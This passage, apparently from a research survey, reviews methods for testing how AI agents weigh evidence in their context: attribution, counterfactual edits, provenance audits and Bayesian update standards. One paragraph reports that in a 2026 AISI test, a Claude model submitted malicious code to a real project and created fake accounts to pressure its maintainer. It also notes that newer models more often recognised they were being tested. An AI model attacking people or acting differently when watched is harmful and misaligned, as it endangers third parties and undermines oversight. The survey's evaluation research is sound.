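The most important limitation is that the researchers calculated the scores only for the prompt before the agent's final action. Suppose a lesson advises a purchasing agent to check delivery terms, and the agent does so in its first step. By the last step, the delivery terms are part of the current trajectory, so the agent no longer needs the lesson. The lesson would receive a low score even if it had determined the whole plan.

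Within a single pass through the model, early layers can also move information from a lesson into later tokens, and the final layers can then get it from those tokens. We would therefore expect the current trajectory to matter more in later layers even if the model had used the lesson.

### Cached computation in a small agent

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, studied this kind of movement in a transformer small enough to examine closely, with three layers of four heads each. It learned to navigate a 5 by 5 grid with a hidden reward, and a tree-shaped maze with up to 127 locations and a reward at the end of one branch.

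Each token in the agent's memory recorded one step of earlier exploration: the location, the action, the next location and the reward. The last token, the query, contained only the agent's current location. The researchers trained the model to predict the best action from there, then froze its weights and tested it in new environments where every location had an unfamiliar code. In the grid, it performed almost perfectly after encountering the reward once. In more than 60% of tests, it also took shortcuts it had never seen, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

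An agent that plans a route at decision time should need the steps between its location and the goal. Fang and Rajan first looked for these steps with integrated gradients. Memories near the current location and the goal had high scores, while those in between had low or zero scores.

They then tested how much the model depended on particular memories by blocking attention to them. They stopped the query in one layer from attending to any memory involving a chosen location, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the best action. Unlike deletion, this left the memories in the context, so other tokens could still use them. Blocking the intermediate locations had no noticeable effect in either environment.

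The grid and the maze seem to have produced different strategies. In the grid, blocking memories near the current location or the goal harmed performance only in the second layer. By that layer, a simple linear model could recover the agent's coordinates and the direction of the goal from the query's internal vector. Fang and Rajan conclude that the model builds a map from its memories, calculates the direction of the goal and moves that way.

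In the tree maze, the best action is usually to go back towards the root, except at the six locations on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent has to turn left or right. When the researchers restricted the query in the last layer to memories involving the agent's current location, the agent's choices did not get worse. Of these memories, those of steps along the path to the reward were sufficient, even if the recorded step went away from the goal, but those of steps off the path were not.

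A memory of one step doesn't contain enough information to show whether that step lies on the path to a distant reward, but the researchers could recover this from the memories' internal vectors. It became recoverable in earlier layers for steps near the goal or far from it than for steps in between. They conclude that memory tokens exchange information in the early layers, connect neighbouring steps and mark those on the path. By the last layer, the model can take the answer from a memory of its current location.

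The intermediate memories can therefore matter even though the query doesn't attend to them when it chooses an action. Similarly, in the supplier case, suppose the prompt states that inspectors are right 95% of the time before giving the inspector's report. While processing the report, the model could combine the two and store strong support for B in the report's tokens. Blocking attention from the decision to the accuracy figure would then change nothing. But changing the figure to 80% before the model processes the prompt should lower the belief in B from 0.826 to 0.5.

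Some details of Fang and Rajan's account remain uncertain. They blocked attention in one layer at a time, so the query could have obtained the same information in another layer. Blocking it in all three layers at once would be a stronger test. Recovering information from a vector also doesn't prove that the model uses it, although the tests with restricted memories support this interpretation.

The gradient result needs a different explanation from the blocking result. Gradients with respect to the original inputs should include information that passed through other memories, so caching alone wouldn't give intermediate steps a low score. The baseline may be responsible, because it removed only the recorded actions and kept the locations and rewards. A model that connected steps by matching their locations could use a memory heavily without that memory's recorded action receiving a high score.

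### Replacing the evidence's internal contribution

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, used a more direct test on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prepared pairs of prompts that differed only in a piece of evidence, such as whether it gave a year as 2024 or 2029. The contribution of the evidence *E* to a later position *i* in one layer is:

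contribution_i(E) = Σ over heads, Σ over j in E of α_ij v_j W

This is the part of the attention output that comes directly from the evidence tokens. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the evidence's contributions.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and replace the corresponding contributions with the saved ones.
3. Measure how much of the original response's probability returns.

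Replacing the evidence's contributions recovered between 85.9% and 93.9% of the effect. Restoring only the attention weights on unchanged tokens and replacing contributions from unrelated positions each recovered less than 2%. The evidence therefore influenced the response mainly through what its own tokens supplied, and hardly at all by redirecting attention among the other tokens. The attention weights on the evidence still matter, because they are part of its contribution.

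The researchers also weakened the contributions while the models were writing facts they had originally stated correctly. When they removed the contributions completely, the chosen token changed in 43.5% to 87.5% of cases, depending on the model. Doing the same to other parts of the prompt changed it in at most 4.2% of cases.

They then strengthened the evidence's contributions at points where models had written text that contradicted or went beyond their documents. At four times the normal contribution, the models stated the supported fact in 57.5% of continuations, up from 28.8%. Adding a random vector of the same size gave 25.0%. In many of these cases, the evidence apparently did move the model toward the supported fact, but too weakly to determine what it wrote.

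Contributions at the moment of the answer can still miss a document that the model needed earlier. Chen and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers required two passages. The bridge passage identified something that the model needed to find the answer, and the other passage contained the answer itself. The table shows how far each change reduced the log-probability advantage of the correct answer:

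| Model | Bridge passage deleted | Bridge passage's direct contribution weakened | Answer passage deleted | Answer passage's direct contribution weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.98 | 0.09 | 5.82 | 4.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.27 | 0.14 | 5.46 | 3.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.07 | 0.43 | 4.50 | 3.42 |

Deleting the bridge passage clearly hurt performance, but weakening its direct contribution to the answer had little effect, especially in Qwen and Mistral. The passage's information had probably reached the answer through other tokens. Fang and Rajan inferred the same pattern in their small agent, but this experiment used ordinary language models and included deletion as a comparison.

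In another experiment, two sources contradicted each other and the prompt identified one as primary. Weakening the primary source reduced the advantage of its answer by 5.12 to 6.43, and weakening the other source increased it by 3.34 to 5.30, so both sources influenced the models. But the models preferred the primary source's answer only 28.4% to 34.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% to 26.3% when they saw neither source's claim. They depended on the primary source but often gave it too little weight to follow the instruction.

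### Choosing an internal test

These methods can't detect a failure of selection, because a document that never entered the context leaves no trace in the computation. Attention can help with the next question, which is whether the model located a document that did enter. The methods differ more in what they can establish about dependence and weighting:

| Method | Dependence | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
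| Raw attention weights | Suggest where to look | Not a measure of effect |
| Attention with learned coefficients | Predicts the effect of deletion | Estimates its size, if documents don't overlap much |
| Integrated gradients | Give each input a share of the effect | Give its size and direction, relative to the baseline |
| Blocking attention | Tests one route at a time | Measures the loss when that route closes |
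| Replacing contributions | Tests whether chosen tokens carry the effect | Measures how much of the effect they carry |

Blocking attention to a record is most informative alongside deleting it. If deletion changes the decision but blocking attention at decision time doesn't, the model probably used the record earlier and stored the result elsewhere. As with ablation, the evaluator still needs a separate standard for how much influence the record should have had.

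Most outside evaluators can't run any of these tests on commercial models because they lack access to the models' internals. Liu, Amjad and colleagues couldn't test their method on proprietary models because they needed the attention scores. Blocking or replacing internal states also requires control of the computation. Developers can run such tests on their own models. For outside evaluators, testing an open model instead is a poor substitute, since attention-based scores that are accurate for one model can be highly inaccurate for another. An evaluator who can only send prompts has to change the evidence and observe what the agent does.

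## Changing what the evidence says

A counterfactual prompt copies the original prompt but changes one fact, source or detail, keeping the task, document positions and format the same. Unlike deletion, this leaves no gap for the agent to notice, and it lets the evaluator check for a specific new answer. For example, a purchasing agent's only evidence might be an inspector's report naming supplier B. If the evaluator deletes the report, the agent has to guess and may still order from B. If the evaluator changes the name to A, an agent that uses the report should order from A.

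The table gives the belief in B for three agents in the supplier case after different edits:

| Edit | Weighs correctly | Counts the copy as independent | Reads only the inspector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.543 | 0.950 |
| Inspector's report names A | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Inspector's report comes from an ordinary source | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Both ordinary reports name B | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.950 |
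| Documents in reverse order | 0.826 | 0.543 | 0.950 |

All three agents respond to a change in the inspector's finding. Attributing the inspector's report to an ordinary source keeps the finding and changes only how much the agent should trust it. The double-counting agent then orders from A, while the other two choose at random. The ideal agent does so because it has one report on each side, and the other agent because it ignores ordinary reports. Changing the ordinary reports distinguishes these two agents, because only the ideal agent's belief changes.

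### The context-contrast score

Run and Ding measure the effect of an edit by the distance between the agent's action probabilities in two contexts, *C* and *C′*:

contrast = D(π(· | o, C), π(· | o, C′))

The observation *o* is the same in both, and *D* can be any measure of how much two distributions differ. A simple choice is total variation:

D = ½ × Σ over actions of |π(a | o, C) − π(a | o, C′)|

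This score ranges from 0 to 1. With two suppliers, it equals the change in the probability of ordering from B. If each agent orders from B with a probability equal to its belief, reversing the inspector's finding gives a score of 0.813 for the ideal agent and 0.540 for the double-counting agent. But if both agents always order from the supplier they think is more likely to be reliable, both score 1 despite their different beliefs.

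A large score also doesn't show that the agent changed its decision in the right direction, so Run and Ding add a second requirement, that the agent earn more with the context that contains better evidence. Suppose an agent distrusts inspectors so much that it orders from whichever supplier they don't name. Reversing the report changes its order every time, for a score of 1. But its order is worth 0.174 with the genuine report and 0.826 with the falsified one, so it fails the second requirement.

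For tasks with many steps, the evaluator needs to measure the distance between sequences of actions. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compares different agents using several distances that would also work for one agent in two contexts. The simplest is how often the first actions differ when both runs begin at the same starting point. Another is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares how often each type of action occurs and ranges from 0 to 1. It ignores order, so it would miss an edit that made a purchasing agent check the delivery terms after ordering instead of before. A third, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, would detect this change.

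### Control edits and the noise floor

A distance can't be negative, so chance variation raises the score on average. Suppose an agent orders from each of two suppliers half the time, whatever the context. If an evaluator runs it ten times with the original prompt and ten times with the edited one, the average total variation between the two sets of orders will be about 0.18, even though the edit had no effect. The evaluator can estimate this noise floor by comparing two batches of runs with the same prompt.

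Repeating a prompt doesn't show how the agent reacts to harmless changes, such as a paraphrase or a different name for the inspector. For this, the evaluator needs control edits, which alter the prompt but shouldn't alter the decision. The effect of interest is then:

effect = change after the real edit − change after the control edit

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows that even strong models can be unreliable across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four that require the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, clause order or image layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their probability of getting 16 tries right, four for each question in a family, averaged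 85.8%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 tries right only 85% of the time. Averaged across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. An evaluator who ran each version of a prompt once could easily mistake these occasional failures for an effect of the edit. The noise floor will differ in other tasks, since 73% of the wrong answers in this benchmark were errors in reading images.

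A single control edit isn't enough either, because an edit can make a question harder even if it preserves the logic. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Using several control edits reduces the influence of any one unusually hard variant.

*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests edits that should affect performance and one that should not. Its models learn the rules of a simulated world from records in their context, each consisting of an image, an action and the image that followed. Swapping actions or outcomes between records made the context less useful, even though every image and action was still there. Reversing the order of the complete records preserved performance. This suggests that the models used the link between actions and their results. However, the reversal test was easy to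 pass because these models, unlike ordinary language models, received no information about the order of the records.

### Changing only the source

In the supplier case, an evaluator can change a report's author without changing its finding. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 450 tasks in which an agent chooses its next action. The study tested five open models on three decisions in each task: the choice of tool and the values of two of its inputs.

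In one task, the correct action is to exchange items in an order. The researchers added a statement that supported this action or one that competed with it, such as an instruction to cancel the order. They labelled each statement once as coming from a trusted current source and once as coming from an untrusted external one. The prompt included a policy on which sources could determine the decision. The table shows how often the models departed from the reference action:

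| Added statement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Supporting, trusted | 5.7% |
| Supporting, untrusted | 6.0% |
| Competing, trusted | 12.2% |
| Competing, untrusted | 9.5% |

Changing the label altered 5.4% of decisions when the statement competed with the correct action and 1.7% when the statement supported that action. Most changes were in the right direction. When a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong. The 1.2% is a rough estimate of the noise, since an agent has no good reason to follow a statement more when its source is less reliable. The same reasoning applies to the 0.6% of decisions that went from wrong to right when a supporting statement became untrusted.

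The untrusted competing statements are the best test of whether the models followed the policy, because the policy gave those statements no authority. They still raised the error rate by 2.8 percentage points. The 12.2% for trusted competing statements is harder to interpret, because the policy authorized the source that the models followed.

Models can also become more accurate with little change in how much they distinguish between sources. Without the policy, the models made errors in 14.9% of cases with an untrusted competing statement and 15.9% of cases with a trusted one. The policy lowered both error rates, but the share of decisions that changed with the label was 5.1% without the policy and 5.4% with it.

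The researchers also found that some unauthorized evidence affected the agent's action only when better evidence was missing. In one task, the user had authorized two bags on a flight, while an old stored preference mentioned four. Qwen3-4B booked two. It booked four when the researchers removed the user's authorization, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This pattern, in which the action is wrong only while the unauthorized evidence remains, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. The figure depends on the researchers' judgments of what counted as authorized, and independent annotators agreed with 78.9% of their labels.

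In all these tests, the source is written next to the claim. A deployed agent often has to work out the source from the tool or file that supplied the text, which may be harder.

### Adding memories that should not matter

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether a user's personal habits influence an agent's work decisions when those habits are irrelevant. In one of the 105 scenarios, the agent must choose how thoroughly to validate a large product catalogue before merging it. Its stored memories mention that the user skims novels, which is a poor reason to choose "quick" over "comprehensive" validation.

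The researchers ran each scenario five times with no memories, five times with memories that expressed a bias such as impatience or thrift, and five times with neutral memories of the same format and length. Their measure is the share of important settings that the memories made worse:

degradation rate = settings that moved to a worse value / all important settings

drift = degradation rate with biased memories − degradation rate with neutral memories

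Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The neutral memories are the control edit, and their low rates show that having memories in the context accounts for little of the effect.

These rates describe worst cases. The researchers used a language model to revise each scenario over up to four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and kept the attempt that worked best. Most of the other models drifted even more than GPT-5.2, so the scenarios didn't merely exploit the quirks of one model. But the rates don't measure how often ordinary memories cause such errors.

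The memories might also have caused drift through shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" in both a memory and a list of settings. To test this, the researchers paired each scenario with biased memories that were written for a different scenario and shared no words with it. The drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. Overlapping words therefore explained more than half of the drift in GPT-5.4 but much less in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the main comparison could not have shown.

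The drift persisted when three memory frameworks selected what to store and retrieve. They often removed the personal context, so a habit from the user's private life reached the model as a general instruction. In such cases, the framework may be at fault, not the agent.

### True statements about a different case

Evidence can be accurate and still not apply to the question. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu et al., 2026) compares such evidence with false statements. One question asks for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015. The model may receive the correct figure, a true statement of the figure for 2016, or a false statement that gives the 2016 figure for 2015. The second and third statements point to the same wrong answer, so the paper can compare their effects directly.

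They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, one option being that there was insufficient information. The results below include only questions that a model had answered correctly without any context:

| Statements, in order | Chose the suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Other case only | 29.3% |
| False only | 75.4% |
| Correct, then other case | 0.5% |
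| Other case, then correct | 1.4% |
| Correct, then false | 3.9% |
| False, then correct | 38.1% |

The correct statement almost eliminated the errors caused by the statement about another case, because the two don't contradict each other. It was less effective against the false statement, where the order of the two statements made a large difference. Neither statement had a source or a date of writing that would justify preferring the one that came first, so reversing them should have been a control edit with no effect on the answers. An evaluator who tried only one order would have concluded either that the models were robust or that they were easily misled, depending on the order. The questions and options came before the statements, so we can't tell whether the models favoured the first statement because it was first or because it was closest to the question.

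In a separate test on 200 of the questions, the models judged whether each statement applied to the question. They recognized that the true statement was about another case only 62.4% of the time. Even when they recognized this, they chose the wrong answer it suggested on 20.3% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Much of this came from OLMo-2-13B, whose rate was 62.3%, compared with 6.9% to 18.8% for the other models.

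Telling the models to use only applicable evidence, and to decline to answer if there was none, roughly halved the errors caused by statements about another case, from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models mostly declined to answer, as instructed. The instruction also told them not to correct applicable evidence with outside knowledge, so when the false statement appeared alone, they were supposed to follow it. The evaluator has to decide what the agent should do with false evidence before scoring its answers.

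### When evidence contradicts what the model knows

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested models with evidence that was hard to believe. In 203 questions about clinical trial results, they replaced the treatment throughout the question and the accompanying trials with a made-up word, a different medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had to decide whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or answer "uncertain".

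Without the trials, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the replacements than about the real treatments, so they had some relevant knowledge. With the trials, they answered questions about the replacements much as they did about the real treatments. Even with a prompt to be sceptical, the replacements raised each model's rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. One model questioned a trial because the treatment was cocaine, but another suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material, and a third began to calculate the effect of a ladder without commenting on the treatment.

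New drugs often have unfamiliar names, so a model has good reason to accept a trial of a drug with a made-up name like "blirbex", but much less reason to accept a trial of a bowling ball. The models treated the two similarly. If they had given enough weight to plausibility, they would have followed the evidence far more often for the made-up names.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish everyday objects from treatments using Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors, then applied it to the word "toaster" as the model read. After about six mentions in the edited trials, the classifier identified "toaster" as a treatment. This didn't happen when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials. Mo and colleagues conclude that the context overrode the model's knowledge. But the vector may instead have come to represent the toaster's role in the text as the thing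 being tested, which even a reader who thought the trial was absurd would need to track.

Models sometimes make the opposite mistake and give the context too little weight. An AI judge classified 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam as cases where the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the standard solution to a well-known riddle even though the evaluator had changed its key condition.

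### When following false evidence is correct

If a user asks what a set of studies found, the agent should report the findings even if they are false. Mo and colleagues' questions began with phrases such as "Given these studies", which, taken literally, suggests that the agent should answer from the studies. The agent could still add a warning, and leaving it out is a clearer fault than answering from the studies. If the user asks which treatment to take, the agent also has to consider whether the studies are credible.

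An agent can also be right to follow false evidence when it can't tell that the evidence is false. Inspectors are wrong 5% of the time, and an agent with only an inspector's report should follow it in those cases too. The evaluator knows that an edited report is false, but should judge the agent by what the agent could have known.

Parametric knowledge can change the correct response. Suppose the agent sees only an inspector's report naming B, but its training gave it reason to favour A. If that knowledge gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, the agent's belief in B should be 19/(19 + 9) = 0.679, and it should follow the report. If the odds are 99 to 1, its belief in B should be 19/(19 + 99) = 0.161, and it should order from A. The same edit should therefore change one model's decision but not another's. An evaluator should first record the agent's answer and confidence without the evidence. For testing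 only whether an agent reads its context, invented suppliers are better because the model can't know anything about them.

The edited prompt also has to make sense as a whole. If an evaluator replaces a vaccine with a bowling ball, the trial may describe injecting a bowling ball, and a model that rejects it may have detected the edit without assessing whether the treatment works. In a long task, the agent's earlier notes may still contain the original fact. The evaluator then has to change the notes too, or let the agent continue freely from the point where it first received the evidence. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* separates the influence of the evidence from that of the agent's written reasoning by keeping the evidence fixed and editing the reasoning.

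An edit may fail to change an agent's behaviour because the agent doesn't believe it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often recognized that an attack would be harmful. It may have disregarded what it was told about the target, or taken it to be part of the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were also more likely to say they were being tested, so we can't assume they attacked less because they gave more weight to the possible harm.

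## Comparing the agent's weights with a Bayesian standard

Deleting or changing a document shows how far an agent's belief moves. To judge whether it moved too far or not far enough, the evaluator needs a standard for how far evidence of known quality should move a belief. Researchers usually derive this standard from Bayes' rule.

### How independent evidence adds up

Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities that each supplier is the reliable one before the agent reads documents d₁ to dₙ. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

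P(B | d₁…dₙ) / P(A | d₁…dₙ) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(d₁…dₙ | B) / P(d₁…dₙ | A)]

If the sources err independently, the last fraction is the product of the documents' separate likelihood ratios. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

The correct weight of a document is therefore its log likelihood ratio. In the supplier case, the weights in favour of B are 2.94 for the inspector's report, −1.39 for the ordinary report and 0 for its copy. An ideal agent adds these weights, so it reaches the same belief whichever report it reads first.

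### Slope and correlation

To compare an agent with this standard, the evaluator records its belief before and after each document and calculates the change in log-odds. This is the observed update, and the log likelihood ratio is the expected one. Over many documents, the evaluator can fit a line:

observed update = a + b × expected update

An ideal agent has a slope *b* of 1. An agent under-updates if its slope is below 1 and over-updates if it is above 1.

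The correlation between the agent's updates and the Bayesian updates measures how consistently one follows the other, whatever their relative size. An agent that always moves half as far as it should has a slope of 0.5 and a correlation of 1, while an agent that moves the right distance on average, but with large random errors, has a slope of 1 and a low correlation.

A model named after the economist David Grether gives the prior belief its own weight:

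log-odds after = α × log-odds before + β × log LR

According to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent with α below 1 neglects its prior, and one with β below 1 draws too little from new evidence. The two faults can occur separately. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) fitted a similar equation to people's judgments and found that they let earlier beliefs fade but overreacted to informative signals. An evaluator who fits only the simple line can mistake a fading prior for a weak response to new evidence.

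### Recovering the weights in the supplier case

Suppose an agent reads the ordinary report, then its copy, then the inspector's report, and states its belief in B after each one. The double-counting agent's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.20, then to 0.059, then to 0.543. In log-odds, the changes are −1.39, −1.39 and +2.94, so the agent gives the copy the full weight of an independent report.

Another agent recognizes the copy but ignores source reliability and treats every source as right 90% of the time. Its belief goes from 0.5 to 0.10, stays there, and returns to 0.5, because it gives each original report a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. The table shows the weights of these agents, with slopes and correlations that assume the evaluator also runs the same cases with the suppliers swapped:

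| Agent | Ordinary report | Copy | Inspector's report | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs correctly | 1.39 | 0 | 2.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counts the copy as independent | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Ignores source reliability | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Moves half as far as it should | 0.69 | 0 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The double-counting agent has an ideal slope. A copy should cause no update, so the agent's reaction to it adds scatter around the line without changing the slope. The agent that ignores reliability also has a nearly ideal slope, because it updates too much on ordinary reports and too little on inspectors' reports, and these errors nearly cancel. Both errors show up when each source is fitted separately, with slopes of 1.58 for ordinary reports and 0.75 for inspectors' reports.

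An evaluator should estimate a weight for each type of source and include exact copies of some sources in the test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that treating sources as independent does no harm when they are independent, so a test can't detect double counting unless some of its sources share an origin.

### Coherence with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared expected and observed updates in models with 0.1 to 15 billion parameters. The models had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. In one example, the candidates are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The researchers measured three things:

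- Prior: how probable each name is after "My favourite author is".
- Likelihood: how probable the evidence is after each name.
- Posterior: how probable each name is after the evidence.

They did this for 6,460 combinations of two candidates, a piece of evidence and an earlier conversation. They call the correlation between the expected and observed updates the Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC). It rose steadily with model size and had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But every model under-updated, as these examples show:

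| Model | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

The smaller GPT-2 model and the Falcon model have almost the same slope but very different correlations. The Falcon model's updates were more consistent, but no larger relative to the expected ones.

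Imran and colleagues preferred the correlation to the average squared gap between the updates because a model that gives every token the same probability would always have two updates of zero, and so no gap. However, the correlation can't detect uniform under-updating, so an evaluator should report the slope as well.

The slopes may be low partly because of how the researchers measured the evidence. The probability of a whole phrase depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds random error to the expected update. This error flattens the fitted line even if the model updates fully. The slopes were lowest for the least probable phrases, which fits this explanation, but the researchers do not settle on a cause.

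A high BCC also doesn't mean that the model's beliefs are accurate, because BCC uses the model's own likelihoods. A purchasing agent that assigned inspectors an accuracy of only 60% would be coherent if it gave their reports a weight of 0.41, even though the correct weight is 2.94.

### Evidence that arrives over many turns

An evaluator who controls how the evidence is generated can calculate the correct belief without using the model's likelihoods. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does this for two of its four tasks and tests seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

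In the simpler task, the model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next flip each time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is:

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 8 heads in 10 flips, for example, the Bayesian estimate of the probability of heads is 0.75. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

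In the other task, the model sees 50 film ratings by one user, works out which of four taste profiles the user has, and predicts the user's rating of another film. The researchers removed the films' titles and genres so that the model had to rely on the ratings. The table gives the distance from the correct beliefs, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is the maximum:

| Belief about | Llama 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
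|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's profile | 61.4 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 45.4 |
| The next rating | 28.1 | 49.8 | 65.7 | 53.0 |

The larger models were better at identifying the profile but worse at predicting the rating. Samanta and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use what the models had inferred. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models saw only each profile's average ratings, while the correct beliefs used the full spread. A small model's vague prediction might match that spread by luck. Better evidence for a failure is that some models predicted ratings more accurately when the prompt stated the profile they had inferred.

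Updating can also weaken during a long interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated games against one of two types of opponent, each with a fixed probability of choosing each action. If one type chose action A 80% of the time and the other 20%, every A would have a weight of 1.39, like an ordinary report in the supplier case. The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated "internal beliefs" with probes, linear models that predict the opponent's type from a model's internal vectors.

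Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs began with a slope of about 1, but its later updates were too small. Across the models, the BCC of the internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. It fell that far by turn 3 in a poker game and a hidden-identity game. An opponent's action is as informative in round 10 as in round 1, so an ideal agent's updates would not shrink. The probes could account for some of the fall in slope if they rarely give probabilities near 0 or 1. Even so, an evaluator who tests only the first few turns could miss a serious decline.

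### Predictable changes of mind

An ideal agent can't predict the direction of its next update. If it expected the next report to raise its belief in B, it should already have raised it. This is called the martingale property:

E[next belief | everything known now] = current belief

Suppose an agent treats every ordinary report as if it were two. After one report for A, its belief in A is 0.941 when it should be 0.8. A second, independent report will also name A with probability 0.68. If it does, the agent's belief rises to 0.996, and otherwise it returns to 0.5. The weighted average of these is 0.837, so the agent's belief falls on average after the second report. An ideal agent's belief would move from 0.8 to either 0.941 or 0.5, and its average would stay at 0.8.

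Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, used two measures based on this property. The martingale score is the slope when an evaluator regresses each update on the belief that preceded it. Excess movement compares how far beliefs travel with how much uncertainty they remove:

excess movement = Σ (change in belief)² − fall in (1 − Σ belief²)

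The sums run over all the options. For an ideal agent, both measures are zero on average. A negative martingale score and positive excess movement indicate overreaction. The opposite signs indicate entrenchment, where the agent moves further towards what it already believed. In the example, the excess movement from the second report averages 0.183 for the overreacting agent and 0 for the ideal one.

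The researchers had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of experiments in seven biochemical search problems. In one, a model had to find the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. A judging model read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each option being part of the best combination. The researchers also estimated these probabilities from how often the models chose each option, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

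In the six problems where beliefs could be analysed, the models overreacted by both measures at every step, even when the prompt hid all the chemistry. Their beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on later ones.

Measurement errors can make even an ideal agent appear to overreact. If the judge overestimates a belief at one step, the next estimate will probably be lower, so the agent appears to have raised its belief too far and then lowered it. With such errors added, a simulated ideal agent had a martingale score of −0.035 and an excess movement of 0.024.

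Akke and colleagues corrected the score by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the later change. They also estimated how much noise contributed to excess movement and subtracted it. The ideal agent's values were then 0.002 and −0.001, neither clearly different from zero. The corrections assume that errors at different steps are unrelated. That assumption would be wrong if the judge always mistook emphatic wording for certainty.

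Neither measure shows whether an agent uses its evidence well. An agent that ignores everything it reads never changes its belief, so it gets a perfect score of zero on both. The signs of the measures can also be misleading. When the double-counting agent reads the copy, its belief in A rises from 0.8 to 0.941. This counts as entrenchment because the agent already leaned towards A, but its fault is giving too much weight to a document that adds no evidence.

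### Source reliability, shared origins and order

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models act on the track records of two sources that contradict each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. Taken at face value, these records give likelihood ratios of 7 and 1, so the agent's belief in the better source's claim should be 0.875. If the records are swapped, an agent that always chooses the more probable claim should always switch, so the rate at which it chooses a given claim should shift by 100 percentage points.

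Other models fell between the extremes of GPT-6 Sol, which always switched, and Qwen3.8-27B, which didn't respond to the swap:

| Model | Identified the better source | Shift when the records were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |

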